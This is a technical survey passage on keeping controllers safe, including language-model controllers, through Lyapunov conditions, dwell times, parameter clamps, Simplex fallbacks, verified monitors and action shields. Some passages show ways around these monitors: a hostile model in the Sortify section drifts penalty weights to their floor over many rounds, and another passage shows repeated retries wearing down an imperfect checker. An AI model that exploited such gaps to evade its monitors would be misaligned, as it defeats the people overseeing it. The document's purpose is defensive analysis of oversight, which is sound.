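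A1 and A2 have no common Lyapunov function, because the right sequence of switches between them makes the state grow without limit. A smaller range can have one. With θ between 0.49 and 0.51, for instance, x² + y² falls under every setting. Some plants do not have this problem. A speed controller that measures every 0.1 s and has a gain between 5 and 15 at least halves the size of the error at each step, so the size of the error is itself a common Lyapunov function. A failed search for a quadratic function does not prove that switching is dangerous. Lin and Antsaklis give a pair of modes that has no common quadratic Lyapunov function but is stable under any switching, which can be shown with a more complicated function.

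*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) implements this idea as a projection. The method starts from a backup controller with a known Lyapunov function V and adds a neural network whose output is initially zero. Training then proposes changes to the network. A change is permitted if V still falls at every step by at least a fixed fraction of the fall that the backup guarantees. To find the permitted change nearest to the proposed one, the software measures how recent changes affected safety in a set of test scenarios and estimates how far that effect could depart from linear. It then solves a small optimisation problem and reruns the scenarios. If any of them fails, it makes the estimate more cautious and tries again.

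In one experiment, the network learned to imitate a deliberately harmful expert that pushed a simulated object too hard and erratically, and failed to bring it to rest from many of the states. The trained controller moved towards the expert's behaviour but kept the region from which the backup could stabilise the object. Since every accepted controller lowers the same V, switching among them would also be safe if the condition held in every state. Cao and colleagues check it only in a finite set of selected scenarios, which they call a surrogate for exhaustive verification. A language model could propose the changes instead of the harmful expert, but the guarantee would still not cover the states between the tested scenarios.

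### A minimum wait between changes

If no common function exists, the engineer can restrict the timing. In the example, the worst that either mode can do to the size of the state in t seconds is to multiply it by √10 · e^(−0.1t). That factor falls to 1 when

t = ln(√10)/0.1 ≈ 11.5 s.

If the software rejects any change made within 11.5 s of the last one, the state cannot grow from one change to the next, and a slightly longer wait makes it shrink. The wait cannot be much shorter than 11.5 s, because changes every 11.42 s (23 quarter turns) can still enlarge the state by about 1% each time.

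Control engineers call this minimum wait the dwell time. Lin and Antsaklis state that a sufficient one exists whenever each linear mode is exponentially stable by itself. They also describe a looser rule, the average dwell time τ, which allows at most N₀ + t/τ changes in t seconds. The model can then make a few quick changes if it spaces later ones further apart. In the example, with N₀ = 3 and τ just above 11.5 s, the system remains stable, but this calculation guarantees only that the state stays within 100 times its starting size. That bound may be too loose for a system with a safety limit on the state. Even the strict wait allows the state to reach about three times its starting size within a single mode.

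Branicky gives a condition that depends on the state instead of the clock. Each mode keeps its own Lyapunov function, and the system may return to a mode only if that mode's function is lower than when the system last left it. In the diverging sequence, V₁ is about 9 when the system leaves A1 and about 820 when it returns half a second later, so the rule would block the return. The next chance to return comes about one second after the change and lasts about 0.03 s. The model could change settings far more often than every 11.5 s, but the software would need an accurate measurement of the state. The guarantee is also weaker, because a state that starts close to rest will stay close but may never reach it.

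A rate limit can serve the same purpose if the engineer derives it from the proof. The function

V = (10 − 9θ)x² + (1 + 9θ)y²

falls at a rate of 0.2·V while θ is constant. Moving θ adds at most 9·V times the speed at which θ moves. V therefore keeps falling if θ moves by less than 0.2/9 ≈ 0.022 a second, or takes more than 45 s to cross its range. A faster ramp may or may not be safe, and smoothness alone does not settle it, because a parameter that slides back and forth in time with the spiral can also drive the state up.

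### A power limit that holds for every output

The guarantee is much simpler when the limit applies to the command itself. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (Wadayama, 2026) describes a simulated radio transmitter that divides its power among eight channels. Each channel carries at most 2 bits per symbol, so extra power is wasted on a channel already close to that maximum. A fast inner algorithm sets the amplitudes, whose squares are the powers. In the proposed design, a language model reads a summary of the channels every one to three seconds, along with a policy such as "Prioritize channels 7 and 8". It returns a weight for each channel and, optionally, a new cap P on total power, but it never sets an amplitude.

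Each pass of the inner algorithm has three steps:

1. It moves the amplitudes in the direction that most increases the weighted sum of the channels' information rates.
2. It raises any amplitude below 0.1 to 0.1. At zero, the algorithm would see no benefit from a small increase, and the channel could never come back.
3. If the total power exceeds P, it multiplies every amplitude by √(P / total power).

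Suppose the cap P is 40 and two channels have amplitudes 6 and 4. Their total power is 36 + 16 = 52, so the final projection multiplies both amplitudes by 0.877. The powers become 27.7 and 12.3, which total 40. Because this projection comes last, the total stays within the cap after every pass, whatever weights the model has chosen. Proving this requires no plant model or braking distance, because the power depends only on the amplitudes the algorithm has just set.

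The model can change the cap, however, and software clamps it to a range from P_min to P_max. The default is 40, but the limit that holds whatever the model outputs is P_max. An operator with a legal limit on transmission power would have to set P_max to that limit.

The other guardrails deal with the weights and failures. The software sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, or uses equal weights if no weight is positive. It smooths the weights and the cap with β = 0.5. It keeps the last values if the connection fails, the answer is unreadable, or the answer has the wrong number of weights. Wadayama counts the model's written reasoning as a fifth guardrail, which can help a person audit the system afterwards but doesn't restrict anything.

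In tests with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, four policies led to clearly different allocations. When asked to maximise total throughput, the model kept the weights equal and the system reached 13.8 bits, the same as the inner algorithm reached without a language model. When asked to shut down the three weakest channels, the model gave them almost no weight, and they carried almost no information. When asked to minimise power while keeping the total above 10 bits, it lowered the cap from 40 to about 18, and the total settled near 10 bits. The inner algorithm doesn't enforce that floor, so meeting it depends entirely on the parameters the model sets.

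In another test, the policy was to equalise the channels, and the strong and weak channels swapped strengths halfway through. At the end, the best and worst channels differed by 0.22 bits with the language model and 0.55 bits with fixed equal weights. Equal weights are meant to increase total throughput, so the comparison shows that the model followed the policy, but it doesn't show that the model did better than a simple rule for favouring weak channels.

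### Sortify's limits over many rounds

Sortify, which Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Let the Agent Steer*, ranks products for real customers of the online retailer Shopee in two South-East Asian markets. The ranking formula has seven adjustable parameters. In each round of about four hours, a search program tries 5,000 combinations on logged data and publishes the best, and the system then measures how customers respond. The program maximises

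10 × (relative gain in the influence of sales value on the ranking) − Σ λⱼvⱼ²,

where vⱼ is the amount by which a combination violates constraint j, such as a minimum influence for advertising, and λⱼ is the penalty weight for that constraint.

Once a round, a language model adjusts the numbers that frame this search. One kind is the intercept in a forecast of online results:

online change = slope × offline change + intercept.

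The model can set a change to each intercept and a multiplier for each penalty weight. Code clamps each intercept change to ±0.1 and each multiplier to between 0.5 and 2.0. It also keeps the penalty weights themselves within overall limits, for example 1,000 to 80,000. Four further layers extract the answer from surrounding text, check its format, reject references to unknown forecasts and make no change if the call fails. The remaining layer is an instruction in the prompt to respect the limits, which the model may not follow.

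Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot destabilize the system even under adversarial or degenerate outputs". But most of these limits apply to a single round, and a hostile model would have many. A model that doubles a penalty weight every four hours can move it from 1,000 to 80,000, the whole permitted range, in seven rounds, or about 28 hours.

Lowering a penalty weight is more worrying than raising it, because it weakens the constraint. Weights start between 15,000 and 30,000, and an automatic rule raises a weight by 28% after a round that violates its constraint. If the model halves the weight each time, it still falls by 36% per round. A weight of 15,000 therefore reaches the floor of 1,000 in seven rounds, even if the ranking violates the constraint in every round. The penalty for a 4% violation is 24 points at a weight of 15,000, but only 1.6 points at 1,000. Cheng and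 colleagues put typical gains at 0.5 to 2 points, so the gain from breaking the constraint can then exceed the penalty.

None of the seven layers limits the running total of the intercept changes. An automatic calibration step corrects roughly a fifth of the forecast error each round, but a model that adds 0.1 to the intercept every round can still shift the forecast by about 40 percentage points in seven rounds and eventually by about 50. Cheng and colleagues report online changes ranging from about −11% to +13% for individual rounds in the first market.

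Their claim is correct in a narrow sense. The model cannot write a ranking parameter itself or push a penalty weight outside its limits, and a failed call does not stop the search. But the limits do not ensure that the ranking respects its constraints or settles. Even in ordinary use, the ranking did not fully settle. Over seven rounds in the first market, the parameter for orders from advertisements swung between 1.96 and 8.91, a factor of 4.5. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a real conflict between advertising and other products. They note that the second swing was narrower than the first, but two swings are too few to establish a trend. Their evaluation covers only 30 rounds of normal operation, so it cannot test a claim about adversarial outputs.

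The commercial results are promising but mixed. In the first market, the change in sales value relative to a control group went from −3.6% in the second round to +9.2% in the seventh, but the latter figure comes from an early-morning period with only about 12,000 impressions. A measure of value to advertisers was negative from the third round on and ended at −8.9%. In the second market, sales value was higher than the control group's in only 30% of the first 11 rounds. After 12 more rounds, people picked the one set of parameters that had raised both sales value and advertising revenue, and froze it. In a seven-day test, it raised sales value per user by 4.15% and advertising revenue by 3.58%, and Shopee adopted it. The strongest evidence is therefore for a fixed ranking that people had selected and the language model no longer changed.

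### Medical rules without a proof

*Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Lops, Ramdan and colleagues, European Control Conference, July 2026) applies rate limits and state-dependent caps to a simulated insulin pump. Every three minutes, a controller trained by trial and error proposes an insulin rate. A small language model, Falcon-RW-1B, suggests a dose based on the glucose level, announced meals and the time of day. A fixed formula blends the two, giving the language model 60% of the weight when the controller's output is widely spread.

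A safety layer then stops insulin when glucose is below 90 mg/dL, limits it to 0.02 units a minute between 90 and 110, and limits it to 2 units a minute above that. After any reading below 70, it caps the rate at 0.10 units a minute for half an hour. The rate may change by at most 0.03 units a minute from one step to the next.

Over 20 simulated days for each of ten virtual adults, the blended controller kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL 86.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the trained controller alone and 59.2% for a conventional controller. Average time below 70, where low blood sugar becomes dangerous, fell from 5.3% with the trained controller alone to 2.4% with the blended controller. For one virtual patient, however, time below 70 rose from 0.3% to 11.3%, or from about 4 minutes to 2.7 hours a day. The same safety layer was active in both cases.

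The rules limit the pump's insulin delivery but don't directly limit the patient's blood glucose, which is where the danger lies. Insulin takes time to absorb, so stopping the pump at 90 mg/dL doesn't affect the insulin already under the skin. A safety proof would need an invariant set that includes that insulin as well as the current glucose level. Lops and colleagues left formal verification to future work and instead checked whether the rules did what their designers intended. The low-glucose rule reduced the dose almost every time it was triggered and improved the outcome in 94% of cases.

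Two of the rules also conflict, and this would have to be resolved as part of verification. As written, the rate limit applies to decreases as well as increases. If the pump is delivering 0.3 units a minute when glucose drops below 90, one rule requires it to stop at once, but the rate limit allows it to stop only after ten steps, or 30 minutes. From the maximum of 2 units a minute, stopping would take more than three hours. A rate limit should slow only changes that can add risk, so this one should apply only to increases and let the pump stop immediately.

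## Handing control to a verified fallback

Parameter limits work when an engineer can find a range in which every value is safe, but often nobody can, for example when the language model issues the commands itself. The Simplex architecture lets an untrusted controller run the plant while a monitor watches the plant's state. The monitor hands control to a simpler, verified fallback controller before the plant reaches a state from which it could not recover. A return rule determines when the untrusted controller gets control back.

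### An architecture built for upgrades

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex in the 1990s so that factories and armed forces could change control software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that turned down a better process because the last attempt to change its control code had halted production. The standard protection against failure was to run identical copies of a program and take a majority vote. Voting does not protect against a bug, because every copy has the same one. It also obstructs upgrades. If only a minority of the copies are upgraded, the old copies outvote them, and if a majority are upgraded, a fault in the new version brings the system down.

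Simplex allows the controllers' outputs to differ as long as the plant stays within its safety limits. In one demonstration, audience members inserted bugs of their choice into software that was balancing an inverted pendulum. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but not a fast one. The system runs the fast one through a verified routine that lets it rearrange items but not add, change or delete any. The routine then checks that the list is in order, which is much quicker than sorting it. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

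Commands to a plant are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering angle is correct. But the monitor only has to check whether the fallback could still recover the plant after the command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the main controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the second one can handle.

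### When to switch

The proof starts from an invariant set for the fallback. For the car with 6 m/s² brakes, this is the set d ≥ v²/12. At each check, the monitor computes whether the car could leave this set before the next check. If it could, the fallback takes over while the car is still inside and keeps it there. Otherwise the untrusted controller can continue, because the car will still be in the set at the next check. The car therefore never leaves the set, whatever the untrusted controller does.

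Suppose the untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and the monitor checks every T seconds. Quesel and colleagues' condition, which allows for full acceleration until the next check, then requires the monitor to switch when the distance to the obstacle falls below

vT + T² + (v + 2T)²/12.

At 20 m/s, this gives:

| Time between checks | Switch distance |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 34.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 47.0 m |
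| 2 s | 92.0 m |
| 4.9 s | 196.0 m |

The last row uses Astra's median delay in DrivingBench. A monitor that checked only when the language model answered would have to brake for anything within 196 m, so the monitor should run at its own rate. It needs the measured speed and distance and an enforced limit on acceleration, none of which depends on the model's answer. T must also include every delay between measurement and braking, such as the time the brakes take to build pressure.

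Sha lists three properties engineers must verify besides the switching rule. Faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, both run on time, and the fallback works despite every fault the design allows for. The 1995 design could give the safety software higher processor priority, so that a runaway program could not deprive it of computing time.

### NASA's machine-checked proof

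Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a general rule for Simplex systems in PVS, an interactive theorem prover. The rule uses three conditions, which in the car example are:

- S, the safety property: d ≥ 0.
- M, which must hold at a check for the untrusted controller to continue: d is at least the switch distance.
- G, which must hold when the fallback takes over: d ≥ v²/12.

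To prove that S always holds, an engineer has to show that

1. the system starts with S true and with M or G true;
2. after any run of the untrusted controller in which M held at the last check, S is true and so is M or G;
3. the fallback, starting from G, keeps S true for as long as it runs.

PVS has checked that these three facts imply safety, so engineers only have to prove them for their own plant. The untrusted controller can remain a black box as long as its acceleration is bounded.

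In the first worked example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop before a line near a wall. Proving the vehicle safe revealed a limit on the time between checks. If the vehicle can accelerate and brake at 6 m/s² and the line is 54 m away, the limit is 3 seconds. In that time the vehicle can cover 27 m and reach 18 m/s, and it needs the other 27 m to stop.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues add a proved rule for returning control and apply the framework to three drone manoeuvres. In one, the fallback moves a drone sideways to avoid another approaching head-on. If the required separation is 50 m and the drone can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², the move takes 5 seconds. If each drone flies at up to 15 m/s and the system checks once a second, the fallback has to take over when they are 50 + 30 × 6 = 230 m apart. The untrusted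 controller gets control back once the other drone is more than 50 m behind. Another rule shows that the system can get back to that point, but not that it always will.

In another, a drone follows a leader, and the switching condition as printed appears to be wrong. Suppose their speeds differ by at most 10 m/s, the follower brakes at 5 m/s² and the monitor checks every second. The formula then requires only 7.5 m beyond the minimum gap. But the follower can close 10 m before the next check and another 10 m while braking, so the extra distance should be 20 m. This may be a misprint. The proof files are public and contain the condition that PVS checked. Anyone who builds from a machine-checked proof should copy the conditions from the proof files, not from the paper.

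All these instances use simple one- or two-dimensional models that assume exact measurements and a fallback that moves exactly as the equations predict. Slagel and colleagues did not fly a drone or run a learned controller. Their proof would cover a language model as the untrusted component if something enforces the limits on speed and acceleration.

### Checking the backup plan at run time

For a plant with complicated dynamics, engineers may be unable to verify any fallback in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. Their system always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked and that would keep the plant safe forever. At each step:

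1. The untrusted controller proposes one command.
2. A second controller, also unverified, extends it into a full sequence, such as "accelerate for half a second, then brake to a stop".
3. The monitor uses a model of the plant to check whether the whole sequence is safe. If it is, it replaces the stored one. If it isn't, or the check takes too long, the stored sequence stays.
4. The plant executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes it. If only one command is left, the plant repeats it.

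The safety proof is by induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and only another safe sequence can replace it, so the plant stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. A second theorem covers the opposite risk, that the monitor rejects everything. It shows that the untrusted controller always stays in control if each proposal leaves some way to recover, the second controller always finds one, and the monitor recognises it.

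Suppose a car is 60 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, and the untrusted controller requests an acceleration of 2 m/s² every half second. The first sequence needs 47.0 m, so the monitor accepts it. The car is then 49.75 m away at 21 m/s, and the next sequence would need 51.1 m. The monitor rejects it, and the car follows the stored sequence and brakes. Half a second later it is 40.0 m away at 18 m/s. Accelerating again would need 39.3 m, so the monitor accepts. It rejects every later request until the car has almost stopped, about 0.7 m short of the obstacle.

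Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle. An ordinary autopilot was the untrusted controller, and the backup plans came from neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet. It also intervened less than the networks alone. Both kept four aircraft safe, but the networks kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet.

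The method takes computing time and relies on an accurate model while the system runs. For seven simple robots with uncertain positions or small disturbances, a laptop took about 2 milliseconds to compute all the states they might reach. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating a minute of flight for fifteen aircraft on a single processor would take about 16 seconds, longer than the 2 seconds between the controllers' decisions. A late check does not endanger the aircraft, because they follow the stored sequence, but frequent late checks would leave the untrusted controller with little influence.

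### Monitors that can be wrong

Mehmood and colleagues' monitor judges each proposal by calculating from a model of the plant. Other designs use a statistical test or a learned critic, which sometimes accepts a dangerous proposal. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that retries make this much more likely, and language-model planners often retry after a rejection. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten dangerous proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty, the chance is 92%.

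In their solution, the monitor works out the whole set of safe proposals before it receives the model's proposal. The error rate is then the chance that this set contains anything dangerous, and retries cannot raise it. The model must have no other route to the plant, and nothing it writes may influence the set. The risk still adds up over time. At one error per million checks and 20 checks a second, the upper bound on the chance of an error in an hour of driving is 7.2%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the set deterministically, so that the only statistical risk at each check comes from errors in estimating the plant's state.

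### Two fallbacks for a delivery robot

A fallback that can recover from only a few states forces the monitor to switch early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes two fallbacks for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of a planned path on a pavement. Both steer towards a point further along the path. One drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster.

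Before deployment, software calculates the states from which each fallback can bring the robot back without crossing the 1 m limit. It repeats the calculation for different ranges of path curvature, which takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While the robot drives, the monitor accounts only for the curvatures the robot is about to meet. It predicts where the proposed command would take the robot and allows the command if either fallback could recover from there. During a recovery, control can pass only to a fallback with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so it cannot keep switching between the two.

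In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, a fault reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds. The robot stayed within 0.98 m of the path in all 4,000 runs. Using both fallbacks gave a small gain, since the monitor let the robot drift 0.44 m on average before switching, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with each fallback alone.

The physical robot did much worse at first. The monitor looked only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, which had been enough in those simulations. On hardware, the robot strayed up to 11.4 m from the path because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the fallbacks used individually kept the robot within the limit in all 86 interventions. The combination exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, when control went straight to the faster fallback. Only a look-ahead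 of 0.75 seconds kept the robot within the limit in every test.

Jäger and colleagues then used the monitor to supervise a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, with about one brief intervention per run. Their look-ahead of 0.6 seconds was between a value that had failed and one that had worked, and three runs are too few to settle whether it is enough. They also chose the margin by trial and error, so the original proof does not cover it. The monitor's calculations took at most 4.1 of the 50 milliseconds available.

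### Keeping the fallback out of reach

A monitor is of little use if the software it supervises can crash or rewrite it. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa address this by running two isolated virtual machines on one chip. One contains a neural network and ordinary Linux software, while the other contains the monitor and the fallback and has sole control of the motors.

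The first test was a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can recover it. The fallback took over when the index reached 1, and the network got control back when it fell below 0.1. The fallback stabilised the pendulum after a push that the network could not handle. The monitor also switched to the fallback if the network's output was late. The slowest measured output took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

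The monitor checked the current state, not the predicted next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a bad command could therefore push the pole beyond recovery between checks. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and the estimated region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments, but they did not prove the pendulum safe.

In the second test, a rover drove down a corridor using a laser scanner that updated every 100 milliseconds. As obstacles came closer, the fallback limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover. A cardboard box thrown in front of it triggered a stop within one scanner cycle. A simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands, to at most 2 m/s, and the rover still finished the course without a collision.

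The team made the side zones small because the corridor was only about 2 m wide, and justified their size by assuming that the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The attack violated this assumption about the untrusted network. One successful run does not show that the zones are large enough at the higher speed, so their size still has to be checked by calculation.

### Evidence with language models

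None of these experiments used a language model. The untrusted controllers were conventional software or small neural networks, and the NASA work consists of proofs alone. Zheng and colleagues propose Simplex as the run-time layer for systems that contain large models, but their paper is a research agenda and reports no test. In *GURU* (2026), learned agents propose engineering decisions, a rules engine checks them, and validated solvers are the fallback. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for the advice language models give in industry, borrows the separation between proposing and checking, but it does not switch control of a plant or claim the formal guarantees. The closest tested system is Wang, Jiao and colleagues' GPT-4 motorway driver, whose emergency braking is unverified.

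The proofs do not depend on what the untrusted component is, so this gap matters less for safety than for usefulness. A small network trained for one task may need the fallback once per run, but nobody has shown how often a language model would need it.

### Switching too early

A monitor that assumes the worst-case command will often interrupt a harmless manoeuvre. With checks every half second, the fallback has to take over 13.7 m before full braking becomes necessary. Checking every 0.05 seconds reduces this to 1.3 m. The monitor can also use the actual command instead of the worst-case one. If that command holds the car's speed for the next half second, the switch distance falls from 47.0 to 43.3 m.

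Another remedy is to give the main controller information from the safe one, so that it can avoid triggering a switch. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that does this for low-level control. The paper extends the cooperation to object-detection software.

Better software cannot make up for missing measurements. Suppose the sensors give the same readings on dry road and on black ice, and a certain speed is safe only on dry road. A monitor that allows this speed at most 1% of the time on ice will also allow it at most 1% of the time on dry road. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for readings that differ slightly. The remedy is a better sensor or a test, such as braking briefly to measure grip.

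### Switching back and forth

The car in the Black-Box example accelerated, braked, accelerated and braked again within two seconds, because the monitor returned control as soon as the car had 0.7 m to spare. Such rapid switching is uncomfortable and wears out parts. It can also be dangerous, as in the earlier example where alternating between two stable settings made the system diverge.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. In the pendulum experiment, the fallback took control when the index reached 1 and gave it back when the index fell to 0.1. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so the pole had to come back to about a third of the way to the edge. An extra 10 m in the car's return rule would have prevented the second burst of acceleration.

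A dwell time, which is a fixed wait before the untrusted controller gets control back, also works. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses one with a controller trained by trial and error, and returns control only if that controller's next command is also safe. The wait must apply only to the return, because a delay in switching to the fallback would break the safety proof. The first command after a return also needs a check, but the algorithm printed in the 2026 paper on two fallbacks sends that command to the robot unchecked.

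For the rover, a person had to approve the restart after a safety stop. This prevents rapid switching altogether, but it only suits a plant that can wait for approval.

### When stopping is not safe

A parked car or landed drone can stay where it is indefinitely, but an aeroplane in flight cannot stop, so its fallback must be a safe motion rather than a safe position. Mehmood and colleagues gave their F-16s an initial stored plan in which they all flew in circles that did not intersect.

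The third NASA example concerns a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular airspace. The untrusted controller flies the drone within an inner circle. When the drone leaves that circle, the fallback turns it round and flies it back to the centre. The outer ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus the diameter of the turn. For a drone that flies at up to 28.3 m/s, turns at 0.2 radians a second and is checked every second, the minimum width is 28 + 283 = 311 m. The model ignores wind and altitude.

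Circling is safe only until the fuel runs out, so the invariant set has to include the fuel or battery level. Suppose a drone uses 200 W at 10 m/s and its landing site is 2 km away. It needs 200 seconds and 40 kJ to get there. In the second before the next check, it could use 0.2 kJ and fly 10 m further away, which adds another 0.2 kJ to the return trip. The fallback therefore has to take over when the remaining energy falls to 40.4 kJ plus a reserve for landing and headwinds.

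A car that stops in its motorway lane avoids the vehicle ahead but remains in the path of those behind. A better fallback steers to the hard shoulder and stops there. The monitor has to check that a route to the shoulder stays open, and take over before the last such route closes. On a stretch without a shoulder, the car may have to stay in its lane at reduced speed until the next exit, and the proof has to cover that whole drive.

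A safe fallback can still make the task impossible, for example by using up the energy needed to finish it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore adds an earlier check on high-level commands. This check tests whether, after carrying out a command, the vehicle could still pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

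## Blocking or correcting individual actions

A shield checks each of the language model's actions and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation. The model stays in charge of the rest, whereas a Simplex monitor hands the whole plant to a fallback. Software computes the shield from the specification. As with Simplex, the engineer first has to find every state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, because checking only whether the next state is bad is not enough.

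### Computing a shield

Engineers treat the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. At each step, the controller picks an action and the environment picks the outcome, which can be anything the model of the plant allows. The controller wins if the system never reaches a bad state. The computation goes as follows:

1. Start with all the states that are not bad.
2. Remove every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome outside the set.
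3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The states that remain form the winning region. In each of them, at least one action keeps the system in the region whatever the environment does, and the shield permits exactly those actions.

Suppose a car moves along a road divided into cells, at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the controller raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it the same, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. The road is slippery, so a moving car may slide one cell further. The car crashes if it moves more cells than are free ahead of it.

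The first pass removes states at speed 2 with fewer than 2 free cells, because a car that slows to speed 1 may still travel 2 cells. It also removes states at speed 3 with fewer than 3 free cells. The second pass removes states at speed 3 with 3 or 4 free cells, because slowing down could leave the car at speed 2 with fewer than 2 free cells. The third pass removes nothing, so the car needs at least 2 free cells at speed 2 and at least 5 at speed 3. At speed 2 with 5 free cells, the shield blocks speeding up, because that would leave the car at speed 3 with at most 2 free cells. It permits the other two actions.

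For the car that can brake at 6 m/s², the winning region is the set d ≥ v²/12. Suppose a language model chooses one of four actions every half second, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle. For each action, the software adds the distance covered in the next half second to the stopping distance from the new speed.

| Action | Speed after 0.5 s | Distance needed | Safe at 45 m? | Safe at 35 m? |
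|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 21 m/s | 47.0 m | No | No |
| Hold speed | 20 m/s | 43.3 m | Yes | No |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 19 m/s | 39.8 m | Yes | No |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 17 m/s | 33.3 m | Yes | Yes |

At 45 m, the action mask contains the last three actions. If the model holds the car's speed, the car is 35 m away at the next step and the mask contains only full braking. If the menu did not include full braking, the strongest action would be braking at 2 m/s², and the car would need 100 m to stop from 20 m/s. An engineer who removes an action from the menu therefore has to recompute the winning region.

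### Before the choice or after it

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields and applies them in two ways. A pre-shield, or action mask, gives the decision-maker the list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The engineer decides how to pick the replacement, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action that the decision-maker rates highest.

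A mask usually makes better use of a language model than replacement does, because the model can pick the best of the remaining options. With replacement, the car may do something that does not fit the model's plan. If the model proposes accelerating at 45 m and the substitute is always full braking, the car brakes hard even though it could have held its speed.

A mask can go out of date while the model is answering. If the model receives the mask at 45 m and takes half a second to answer "hold speed", the car is at 35 m by then and holding speed is no longer safe. A slow model therefore needs a second check just before execution, with a substitute action ready in case the check fails. Listing the permitted actions in the prompt is not a mask, because the model can still answer with something else.

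### Shields that accept some risk

Some plants have no risk-free actions. A robot on a slippery floor may fall whatever it does, and a shield that tolerated no risk would block almost everything. Probabilistic shields use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. TempestPy calculates the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′),

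where R(s′) is the lowest achievable chance of reaching an unsafe state from s′. It then permits every action whose risk is below a threshold, for example a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

The threshold does not limit the total risk. R(s′) is the risk if the system acts as safely as possible from the next step on, but a language model may take another 5% risk at that step. Taking a 5% risk at each of twenty steps gives a 64% chance of failure. Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids this error by assuming the worst permitted action at every later step.

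When the risk limit is zero, a classical shield, which tolerates no avoidable risk, makes every controller safe and never interferes with a controller that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no shield has both properties.

The proof needs only five states. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right corridor, each of which has a safe door and a fatal door, and the risk limit is 50%. A controller that would take the fatal door in only one of the corridors meets the limit, but one that would take it in both exceeds the limit because the robot always dies. When the robot reaches the fatal door on the left, the shield cannot determine from this what the controller would have done on the right. A shield that permits both fatal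 doors is therefore unsafe, while one that blocks either door interferes with a controller that meets the limit.

The engineer therefore has to choose which risks to permit. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is safe and could not permit anything more without exceeding the limit. To build such a shield from logs, their software starts by permitting only the safest actions, then adds the logged choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst-case risk stays within the limit. They can also update the shield with data from new runs, but only between runs, because updating it during a run can break the guarantee even though every version of the shield is safe by itself.

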